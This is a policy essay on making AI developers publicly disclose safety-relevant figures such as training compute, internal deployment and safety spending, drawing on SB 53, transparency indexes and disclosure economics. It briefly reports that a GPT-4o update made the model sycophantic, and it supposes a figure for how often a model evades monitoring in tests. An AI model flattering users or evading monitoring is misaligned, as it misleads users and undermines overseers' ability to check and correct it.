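# Mandatory public disclosure of safety-relevant figures by AI developers

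## What would AI developers have to publish, and who would read it?

Mandatory disclosure is regulation that makes organisations publish facts about their products or practices but does not tell them what to do about those facts. In the United States it goes back at least to the Food and Drug Act of 1906, which required accurate labelling of ingredients. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 later made companies that sold stock to the public reveal their earnings and liabilities. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) classes nutrition labels, toxic pollution reports and car safety ratings as the same kind of regulation. Under its definition, firms must also publish the facts in a form that allows comparison and update them at regular intervals.

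Legislators now apply mandatory disclosure to artificial intelligence. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the Californian act. Because AI changes quickly, governments risk locking in bad policy if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The act therefore requires the companies, which hold much of the technical knowledge, to produce evidence about risk that public bodies can check.

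Where no law applies, the public depends on what companies choose to release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. IBM got 95, xAI and Midjourney got 14 each, and the average was just under 41. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the indicators and the list of companies have both changed since then, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens once people start using their models.

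### The terms

A safety-relevant parameter is a quantity or fact about an AI system or its developer that helps outsiders judge risk. Examples include the amount of computation that went into a model and whether the company tested the model before its own staff began using it.

Engineers also use "parameters" to mean a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter". A duty to publish safety-relevant parameters does not require developers to publish weights, and the act makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Releasing weights also does not make a company open about safety. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offer open models, yet Wan and colleagues gave them an average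 score of 30 out of 100.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models above a computing threshold set by law. In California the threshold is 10^26 operations, and the state's act covers a company as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic are examples, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names both among the companies that must register with New York State by 1 January 2027. California's definitions may change, since the state's Department of Technology must review them every year, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The review must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

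Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adapt an already trained model. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. Wan and colleagues note that the company no longer disclosed the number in 2025.

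A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Under SB 53, a developer can publish a system card in place of what the law calls a "transparency report". Google published a document of this type, covering its safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks after releasing the model, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

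A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) lists similar plans at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and argues for a law requiring them, partly so that companies could not withdraw them later. The framework sets out what a company will test for and how it will respond. The system card then reports what the company did for a particular model, which readers can compare with the framework.

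Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. Anthropic used its Mythos model widely in-house in the later stages of its development, and OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

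Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Several earlier papers include only models that a company keeps to itself. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, safety evaluations or producing training data, even if outsiders can use the same model. Under the narrower definition, OpenAI could say that a publicly available Codex is not an internal deployment, even though it helps build its own successor. The wider definition seems clearly better for a disclosure rule, because a model with access to the training pipeline can do the same damage there whether or not the public can also use it.

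### Numbers, yes-or-no facts and narratives

Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about their internal models. Some items require a number, others a yes or no, and others a description. The difference matters because a company that wants to reveal little can evade each kind of requirement in a different way.

One number on the list is the share of a company's internal inference (the computing work of running models rather than training them) that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. The company may measure this in FLOP, hours of chip time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). These measures can give different shares, so a company could choose the one that makes it look best.

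A company can also give a range too wide to be useful. According to Wan and colleagues, AI21 Labs gave an exact figure for training compute but reported its carbon emissions in 2024 as between 2 and 300 tonnes. The range may reflect honest uncertainty, but nobody could use it to rank two companies.

A figure such as the share of tests failed also depends on which tests are used. A developer can pick easy ones. It can also, without any bad intent, test a model on questions from its training data, which inflates the score. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data and tests overlap.

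A developer can't answer a yes-or-no question with a range, but it can evade the question through its choice of definitions. If asked whether it tested a model before internal use, a company could count an afternoon with a handful of prompts as a test, or decide that a trial by the team that built the model doesn't count as "use". Anthropic's proposal contains another yes-or-no fact, the developer's self-certification that it complies with its own published framework. A company whose framework promises very little could sign that truthfully.

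Narratives are the easiest disclosures to write without saying much. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, from risk thresholds to cybersecurity, and a true description can be two sentences long or two hundred pages. Many companies published frameworks before any law required them. Transformer reports that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, considers most of these frameworks "inadequate, barely better than nothing".

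A ban on false statements is easier to enforce against exact numbers than against ranges or plans described in general terms. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An invented number is a fairly plain breach. A range that contains the true value is not false, although a court might find it misleading. A plan described in general terms is very hard to prove false. Narratives are still worth requiring, since no number can capture what a company intends to do when a test goes badly, but a law that mainly requires narratives will be easy to obey and hard to enforce.

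### Who would read the figures

Customers could respond to the figures by switching developers. A hospital or bank choosing between two models might prefer the one that failed fewer safety tests, or might write reporting duties into the contract. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, already advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for the new safety and reporting obligations. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than those selling to consumers. This hints that business buyers care about disclosure, though it is only a correlation across 13 companies.

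Some of the developer's own employees already know the true figure and could compare it with the published one. Anthropic argues for banning false statements about a company's framework because existing whistleblower protections would then cover employees who report them. How much this helps depends on who qualifies for protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility.

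Investors could sell their shares or press the board for changes. Most ordinary investors do not read the disclosures that securities law already requires, as *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) acknowledges. Drawing on interviews with mutual fund professionals, it concludes that disclosure still protects the 128 million Americans who hold such funds, because it is used inside the funds. If so, a figure on AI incidents might affect a company's share price even if only a few hundred analysts read it.

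Rival developers would read the disclosures closely. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of how a company allocates its computing power could reveal a new training run well before the model's release, and that news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automated research. Rivals might also copy good safety practices, or try to outdo them to improve their own reputations.

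Outside researchers could check developers' safety tests if developers published enough detail. OpenAI's testing did not catch that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic (too eager to agree with and flatter users), and Transformer suggests that external experts might have. One independent analyst read OpenAI's published tests of whether o1-preview could help make biological weapons. He or she could not tell from them whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

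Regulators and legislators could use the figures to decide whether stricter rules are needed and to check companies against their own claims. They may also receive details that the public does not. SB 53, for instance, requires developers to send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

Some of these people may not understand what they read. Singh and colleagues (2022) argue that disclosures by technology companies are often too technical and fragmented to be of much use to anyone but experts, so somebody usually has to explain them to other readers. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) give this role to third parties such as consumer and environmental groups, which turn raw data into rankings, but they warn that such groups may have agendas of their own. The work is also slow. The team behind the transparency index took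 a year to score 13 companies.

### From publication to conduct

Publishing a figure makes things safer only if people act on it. The standard account of how this happens is the "action cycle" described by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. A rule requires a firm to publish new information. Readers notice the information, weigh it and change what they do. The firm then notices and weighs their response, and changes its own conduct.

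*What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of Fung, Graham and Weil's book *Full Disclosure* (2007), uses restaurants in Los Angeles County to show how disclosure can change customers' choices and, in turn, how businesses behave. Since 1998 each restaurant has had to post a letter grade from A to C in its window, based on its latest hygiene inspection. People see the grade when they decide where to eat. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that hygiene improved.

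Readers tend to act on a figure only when they can understand it, it helps them reach their own goals, and it fits the way they already make decisions. The Transparency Policy Project's *Frequently Asked Questions* applies the same conditions to the firm, which must be able to see and understand its customers' reactions and have some reason to care about them.

The cycle stops if any link breaks, as the label on a packet of food shows. The label changes nothing if the shopper looks only at price and taste, or if she reads it but does not know what "carbohydrate" means. If she understands it but buys biscuits that are low in calories and high in saturated fat, the label has had an effect, but not the intended one of reducing heart disease. Even if she makes the healthier choice, the manufacturer may blame a competitor's advertising for its falling sales and leave the recipe alone. Fung and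 colleagues use this example to separate policies that have effects from policies that are effective. They also describe a real failure. American employers have to label hazardous chemicals in the workplace, but the labels have had little impact, in part because workers could not easily find another job or change the conditions in the one they had.

A law might require an AI developer to publish how often its model evaded monitoring in tests. For the cycle to work, a business customer would have to come across the figure before signing a contract, understand it, and have another supplier with a better one. The developer would then have to work out that it lost the sale over safety rather than price. Each step is possible, but any of them could plausibly fail.

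The final chapter of the book, *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, lists six conditions under which disclosure works best, and frontier AI fits at least two of them poorly. One is agreement on how to measure improvement, whereas Anthropic says that methods for evaluating AI become outdated within months. Another is that it does no great harm if some people end up better protected than others. The chapter contrasts this with leaded petrol, which Congress banned instead of labelling it and letting drivers choose, because lead would have gone on harming children wherever people kept buying it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risks by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. These risks look much more like lead than like restaurant hygiene, because the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would mostly be people who had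 no part in choosing the model.

Customers are probably the wrong readers to rely on for risks of this sort. Officials and the researchers who advise them are more promising, and Ziosi and colleagues describe this use of disclosure when they say that SB 53 should generate evidence for later policy. It requires less of the general public, but the figures have to meet a much higher standard, because an official basing a rule on a published number has to know what the company counted and whether anybody checked.

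## Why would developers not publish these figures of their own accord?

If an argument that economists call unravelling held for AI, a disclosure law would be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. It assumes that sellers know how good their products are and can prove it for free. The seller with the best product will publish the proof, because buyers would otherwise guess too low. Buyers then know that none of the silent sellers has the best product, so they lower their estimate of those sellers' products, and the seller with the second-best product gains by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to each remaining seller in turn, until only the worst has nothing to gain.

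### A worked example

Suppose five AI developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test that everybody trusts. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which, and they credit a silent developer with the average score of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, that average is 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 do better by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the developer with 60 publishes. The average then falls to 30, and the developer with 40 publishes. The developer with 20 can stay silent, but readers can now work out its score.

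Suppose that publishing has drawbacks equivalent to losing 25 points. The developer with 100 is left with 75, which is still more than the average of 60, so it publishes. The average of the remaining four is then 50. The developer with 80 would be left with 55, so it publishes too, and the average drops to 40. The developer with 60 would be left with only 35, so it stays silent. Unravelling stops there, and readers cannot tell the developers with 20, 40 and 60 apart. They assume 40 for each, which is right on average but overrates the worst by 20 points. This matters for safety because readers most need to identify the weakest developers.

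The cost of publishing might be staff time or legal risk. Robert Verrecchia, who worked out this version of the argument in 1983, was mainly interested in the cost of giving useful information to rivals.

A developer may also publish nothing because it has no figure to publish. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that outsiders often cannot tell whether a firm is hiding a number or never had one. If there are ten developers, two at each of the five scores, and only one of each pair has run the test, the five untested developers are silent and their true scores average 60. The tested developers with scores of 20 and 40 benefit from staying silent too, because outsiders cannot tell them from the untested ones, and the seven silent developers average about 51. Unravelling therefore stops early even though publishing costs nothing. A law that made developers publish test results without making them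 run the tests could make things worse, since a developer that expected a poor result would have a reason not to run the test.

In the transparency index described earlier, Wan and colleagues handle this problem sensibly by giving a company the point if it says it does not have a figure and names the supplier that does. A developer that rents its computing power, for example, may need its cloud provider to tell it how much energy a training run used.

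### How people read silence

Unravelling also depends on readers noticing silence and treating it as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. One player, the sender, had private information and could disclose it or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then had to judge what it was. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Their stated predictions of how receivers would act were right on average, so their silence was a sensible response to receivers who were too trusting. Many receivers stayed too trusting unless they got repeated feedback.

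*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports an experiment in Munich, one half of which followed this design. In that half, 78 people played 15 rounds with changing partners. The sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and could either reveal it exactly or stay silent. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. Senders almost never revealed a 0 or a 1. They revealed a 2 about 40 per cent of the time and a 3, 4 or 5 more than 80 per cent of the time.

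When senders stayed silent, the hidden number averaged about 1.25, but receivers guessed about 1.65 on average. The gap is modest because it combines two clusters of receivers. One guessed about 1, close to the truth. The other guessed 2.5, the average of all six numbers, as if they had learned nothing from the silence.

Unlike most readers of AI disclosures, these receivers learned the true number after every round, and Deversi and colleagues found that they grew more sceptical with practice. A bank that buys a model from a silent developer may never learn the developer's score, so it has little chance to improve its judgement. But the bank has far more at stake than a volunteer playing for a few euros, and it can pay an expert to ask for the score. The same paper gives examples from real markets where unravelling failed. Producers of salad dressing did not volunteer a high fat content,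 and film studios avoided showing weak films to critics before release.

### Why vague statements survive

A developer that dislikes its score can give a true but vague statement instead of publishing the exact figure or staying silent. If its score is 40, it can say that the score is "between 40 and 100". A sceptical reader will assume 40, because a developer with a higher score would have claimed a higher minimum. A naive reader will assume 70, the middle of the range. Compared with publishing the exact figure, the range leaves the sceptical reader's estimate unchanged and raises the naive reader's by 30 points.

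In the other half of the Munich experiment, 80 people played the same game, but the sender could disclose any range that contained the true number. Senders most often gave a range from the true number up to 5, almost exactly as the theory predicts. For example, a sender with a 2 said "2 to 5". Only senders with a 0 or a 1 were more likely to stay silent.

Senders disclosed something in 75 per cent of rounds when they could be vague, against 51.5 per cent when they had to be exact. But the ranges misled receivers. If silence counts as a range from 0 to 5, the true number lay 13 per cent of the way up the range on average, while receivers guessed 25 per cent of the way up. Over the whole experiment, Deversi and colleagues classed 57 per cent of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive.

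Receivers made smaller mistakes on average when senders had to be exact, but the difference was not statistically significant across all the games. It became significant when Deversi and colleagues kept only the 70 per cent of games in which the sender had played the best available strategy. They made that cut after seeing the data, arguing that firms have more experience and more at stake than laboratory volunteers. Their point about firms is reasonable, but a result that depends on such a cut is weaker evidence. The finding for naive receivers is stronger, since they made significantly smaller mistakes under the exact rule with or without the cut.

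The drawback of requiring exactness in this experiment was that more senders disclosed nothing. A mandatory rule would remove that option, so it might do more good than the experiment suggests. Some bodies already require exactness without requiring anyone to publish. Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main tester of consumer products, gives each product a verdict such as "very good" and a precise mark, and a company may not advertise the verdict without the mark.

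### What AI developers have published voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a good test of the theory because it records what companies disclose when the choice is mostly theirs. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, relied on information companies had already made public. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team asked companies to submit reports. In 2025 the team asked again, and compiled the reports itself for six important companies that had not submitted one.

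| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that agreed to report | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Not asked | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 of 19 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 of 23 | 41 | 95 |

Each of the 100 indicators is worth one point. In 2025 two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions. They settled the rest by discussion and then let the companies object or clarify, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

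The 2023 results already seem to count against unravelling. For 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one company scored, so most of the facts were possible to publish, yet the average company scored on only 37. In 2024 companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was harmless, such as confirmation that a company did not use human labour to create training data, so part of the earlier silence was probably because nobody had asked.

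Researchers had less success when they asked companies again in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. One company said that its team was too busy, and another that it did not see itself as an AI developer. A third said that this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest-scoring companies all sell to businesses.

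IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big American companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. OpenAI was by then the most valuable private company in the world, so investors do not seem to have assumed the worst about what it left undisclosed.

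Investors and customers may not have noticed what was missing, or they may have noticed and not cared, because the harm from an unsafe model would fall mostly on other people. The index cannot show which explanation is right, but the second is the more serious problem for the theory, because even a perfectly sceptical buyer will not force a developer to publish a figure that does not affect what the buyer pays.

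Companies averaged 9.2 points out of 34 on the resources that went into their models, compared with 13.8 out of 30 on the models themselves and 17.8 out of 36 on their use. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on resources, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored no more than three points. The only fact about resources that a large majority disclosed was who supplied their computing power. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI among six companies that scored zero for basic information about the model, which includes its size and architecture.

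Developers may withhold many of these figures for fear of helping rivals, who could learn from a model's architecture or data sources. But that fear is a poor explanation for not publishing how much a model's training data overlaps with its tests, since a rival would gain little from that figure. More likely, developers have not measured the overlap, or they have measured it and the result makes their test scores look worse.

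In the first two editions of the index, a company could also earn a point for a description of its model's capabilities as vague as "text generation". The 2025 edition asks for the specific capabilities that the company trained the model to improve. The researchers made 55 of the 100 indicators new and left only nine unchanged, so some of the fall in the average score reflects stricter marking.

### Published plans that commit to little

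Safety frameworks are a closer match for the Munich game, because most of the companies that promised to publish one did so, and they could word it as they liked. The companies made the promise at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and six of them, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, never published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that did, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a lower score to a phrase like "we may consider" than to "we will".

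Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. The standard was demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54, three times the median. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

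Stelling and colleagues judged what the frameworks promise, not what the companies do, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

Legal liability, as well as readers' naivety, gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. The public can't usually see a company choose vaguer wording, but xAI's framework is an exception. The draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.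 The timing does not prove a motive, but it is consistent with xAI wanting to avoid an awkward comparison.

xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. OpenAI, which had released GPT-4.1 without one that April, did give a reason. It told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. No law then defined the term for OpenAI, so the company could decide for itself which of its models the word covered.

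## Which figures about computing power, money and staff could be required?

Companies scored worst in the transparency index on disclosing the resources behind their models, although they have to count most of those resources to pay for them. A law could require a developer to publish the training compute of each model, the total computing power it uses per day or month, how it divides that total between training, customers and internal use, and how much it devotes to safety.

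### Training compute

Several governments already use training compute to decide which developers their laws cover. *Training Compute Thresholds* defends this practice, arguing that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, takes a similar view in its *Issue Brief*, which describes compute as a useful proxy until better measures of capability mature.

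Outsiders can check the figure partly because they often own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the work of a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The cloud company knows how many chips it supplied and for how long. To work out the FLOP it also needs the chips' utilisation, meaning the share of their top speed that the training run achieved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, connect the quantities like this:

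cost = FLOP ÷ (top speed in FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

One estimate for the main part of training assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips could cost between about $120 million and $560 million. A regulator who knew only the cost could not determine the FLOP to within a factor of four, and would need the developer's own records to be more precise.

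A developer could also publish an estimate of training compute before a run starts. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies tell the public or trusted partners when a frontier training run will begin and end, and how many FLOP they expect it to take. Readers could then compare the forecast with the final figure and ask about any large gap.

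Training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training (the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text) made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now get much of their improvement from later phases and from other models that help with training, and regulators often don't count the compute used for that work. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though probably more for the whole project, including experiments. Training compute is still good enough for choosing which models to examine more closely, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

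Figures for training compute have a second use. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to report them routinely so that others can work out how much of the progress in AI comes from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms, which would help in forecasting new capabilities.

### What counts as training

The simplest way to lower the reported figure is to leave out part of the work. Suppose a developer builds one model in the steps below. The quantities are invented.

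| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Writing synthetic training data with an older model | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| A failed run, abandoned halfway | 3 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Small experiments | 3 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 |

California's definition lists only the first two kinds of work, which would put this model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold. Including the synthetic data puts it over. A rule therefore has to specify what counts before anyone can compare two developers' figures.

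Fine-tuning should count towards the total, since otherwise a developer could cut pre-training short and do more of the work afterwards. The total is harder to define when a company starts from somebody else's open model. If it included the compute used to train that model, a start-up that used 10^24 FLOP to adapt a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would look like a very large developer. It makes more sense to publish two figures, one for the compute the start-up used and one for the compute used to make the original model.

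Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. There is a good case for counting all the compute used to generate it, including the compute spent on answers the developer discarded, because picking the best of ten answers requires generating all ten. If a developer used the same data for several models and could divide the compute among them, it could bring each one under a threshold by training more models. Counting the full amount toward every model is therefore the safer rule.

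Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", raises the same problem on a larger scale. Counting all of the teacher's training compute in the student's total would make almost any small model look like a frontier model, while counting none of it would make a very capable student look as if it took little compute. When a company distils its own teacher, its disclosures already include the teacher's training run. But Denain and Wu relate Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. MiniMax could report how many exchanges it used, but it cannot know how many FLOP Anthropic used for Claude. A rule could require the student's developer to name the teacher and leave the teacher's compute as a separate entry. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives "auxiliary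 models" a separate case study in its framework for classifying compute.

Failed runs and experiments fit better in a figure for the whole company than in one for a single model, because the developer learns from them but they don't become part of the model. They also use a lot of compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent over roughly the following year. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Even so, a model's total that included experiments would mostly measure the company's research budget, and one experiment may inform several models. The exception is a run that the developer stops and later resumes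 from the saved weights, since the work done before the stop is part of the finished model.

The rules also need to say whether compute used for safety testing counts towards a legal threshold. If it does, a developer just below the threshold could stay there by testing less. Excluding it removes that incentive but gives the developer a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work. Publishing each row of the table separately is probably the best protection against all these problems, because readers can then add up the rows they think relevant.

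Denain and Wu could make their estimates for the Chinese companies only because both companies had to disclose their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For OpenAI, Epoch AI had to combine press reports of the company's compute spending with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train.

### Total compute and the daily-spending proposal

A developer's total compute is all the computing its chips do in a given period. A rule could require developers to report it in chip-hours, electrical power or dollars.

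A post on an online forum argues that every large AI laboratory should have to publish its audited spending on compute almost daily, with at least training and inference listed separately. The total would include chips rented through intermediaries. The post assumes that the first company to build human-level AI would gain a permanent advantage, so a company that got close would secretly spend all it could on compute. If spending were published, rivals would see the jump and raise the alarm. The post also argues that compute spending is far more objective than "risk", which nobody can define in a way that others accept, and that auditors could check it cheaply because public companies already report their cash flow.

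The post admits that laboratories would have a reason to disguise this spending as the cost of other products. It relies on severe financial and criminal penalties for executives to prevent outright fraud. It argues that catching false accounts, though not easy, would be much easier than finding hidden dangers inside a model.

That last comparison is fair, and compute spending is large enough for auditors to take seriously. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in 2025 at $7.33 billion, more than half of its operating expenses. But total spending may not change when a company changes how it uses its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to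 R&D* explains that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense as the chips become available. Its compute base did not move with customers' demand. A company with contracts like these could switch half its chips from customers to a secret training run overnight, and its total spending that day would hardly change. Only a breakdown of spending by use would reveal the switch, and that is the part a company could most easily disguise.

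Daily auditing is also unrealistic. The accounts in Anthropic's filing end on 30 June. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company filed only 26 days after the third quarter ended, too soon to prepare full accounts to the required standard. Developers could publish unaudited readings daily and have auditors check a sample later, but this is a weaker guarantee than the post promises.

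Electrical power would be harder to disguise, because the companies that supply it have their own meters. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its capacity in terms of power over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power understates the growth in computing, though, since newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold over those two years, while its power use rose less than tenfold.

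For other developers, Epoch AI combines statements about power with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. It converts different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Its estimates for December 2025 are as follows.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
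| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because each laboratory belongs to a company that also uses its chips for other things, such as recommending videos or renting capacity to customers. Epoch AI guesses that each laboratory gets roughly half of its parent's compute. Exact figures would be most informative for these two companies, but they also have the most room to shift spending between the laboratory and the rest of the company. SpaceX now rents some of its chips to Anthropic and Google, so a rule would have to specify whether the owner or the user reports them to avoid counting chips twice.

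A rule would also have to set a rate for converting between types of chip, since Anthropic alone uses four. Even an exact total for computing power would be a weak sign of danger, because OpenAI needs a great deal of it just to serve around a billion users. The same number of chips would be far more worrying in a company with no customers.

### Training, customers and internal use

The more informative figure is therefore the breakdown of a developer's chip-hours or spending among training and research, customers, and the company's own use of its models. Charnock and colleagues noted that a change in these shares could reveal a new training run or a large shift towards internal use.

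Anthropic's filing gives a rough breakdown of its compute spending in dollars. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27 per cent went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that up to $640 million went on free access to Claude and at least 66 per cent of the total on training, research and internal use, up from about 52 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

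Even figures this detailed depend on how the categories are defined. If free users count as customers, customers' share of the compute rises from 27 per cent to as much as 34. The remaining category is a bigger problem for anyone interested in safety, because it combines internal use with training. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's own use of Claude took 1 per cent of the compute or 30, so they cannot work out the share of internal inference that Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish.

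Sorting jobs into training and inference would not identify research computing either. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the results, so the chips spend much of a training run doing inference. The definition would have to depend on the purpose of the work, for instance who requested it and what happened to the output. A cloud provider usually can't see this. An auditor would need the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips, and would have to test whether the labels in those records were accurate, because a company could hide a research project by running it through a customer account or calling it product testing.

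### Compute, money and staff for safety

A developer could report the share of its chip-hours, budget or staff that it devotes to safety, meaning work to reduce risks from its models. An auditor could easily confirm the salaries and chip-hours, but not that the work was really about safety.

Much safety work also serves a commercial purpose. Fine-tuning that stops a model from helping to make weapons also makes it more pleasant to use and easier to sell. Cybersecurity staff protect trade secrets as well as keeping a model's weights from terrorists. A company can therefore truthfully report that a larger share of its staff works on safety by relabelling people, without hiring anyone. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If 250 of them did only safety research (an invented number), the safety share would be just under 5 per cent. If the company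 also counted 500 people in fine-tuning, security and content moderation, the share would be 14 per cent.

No major developer appears to publish the share of its computing power that it uses for safety research. OpenAI came closest in July 2023, when it promised to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work. In a letter the following year, it described this as a commitment to "AI safety", a much broader category that could include work it was doing anyway.

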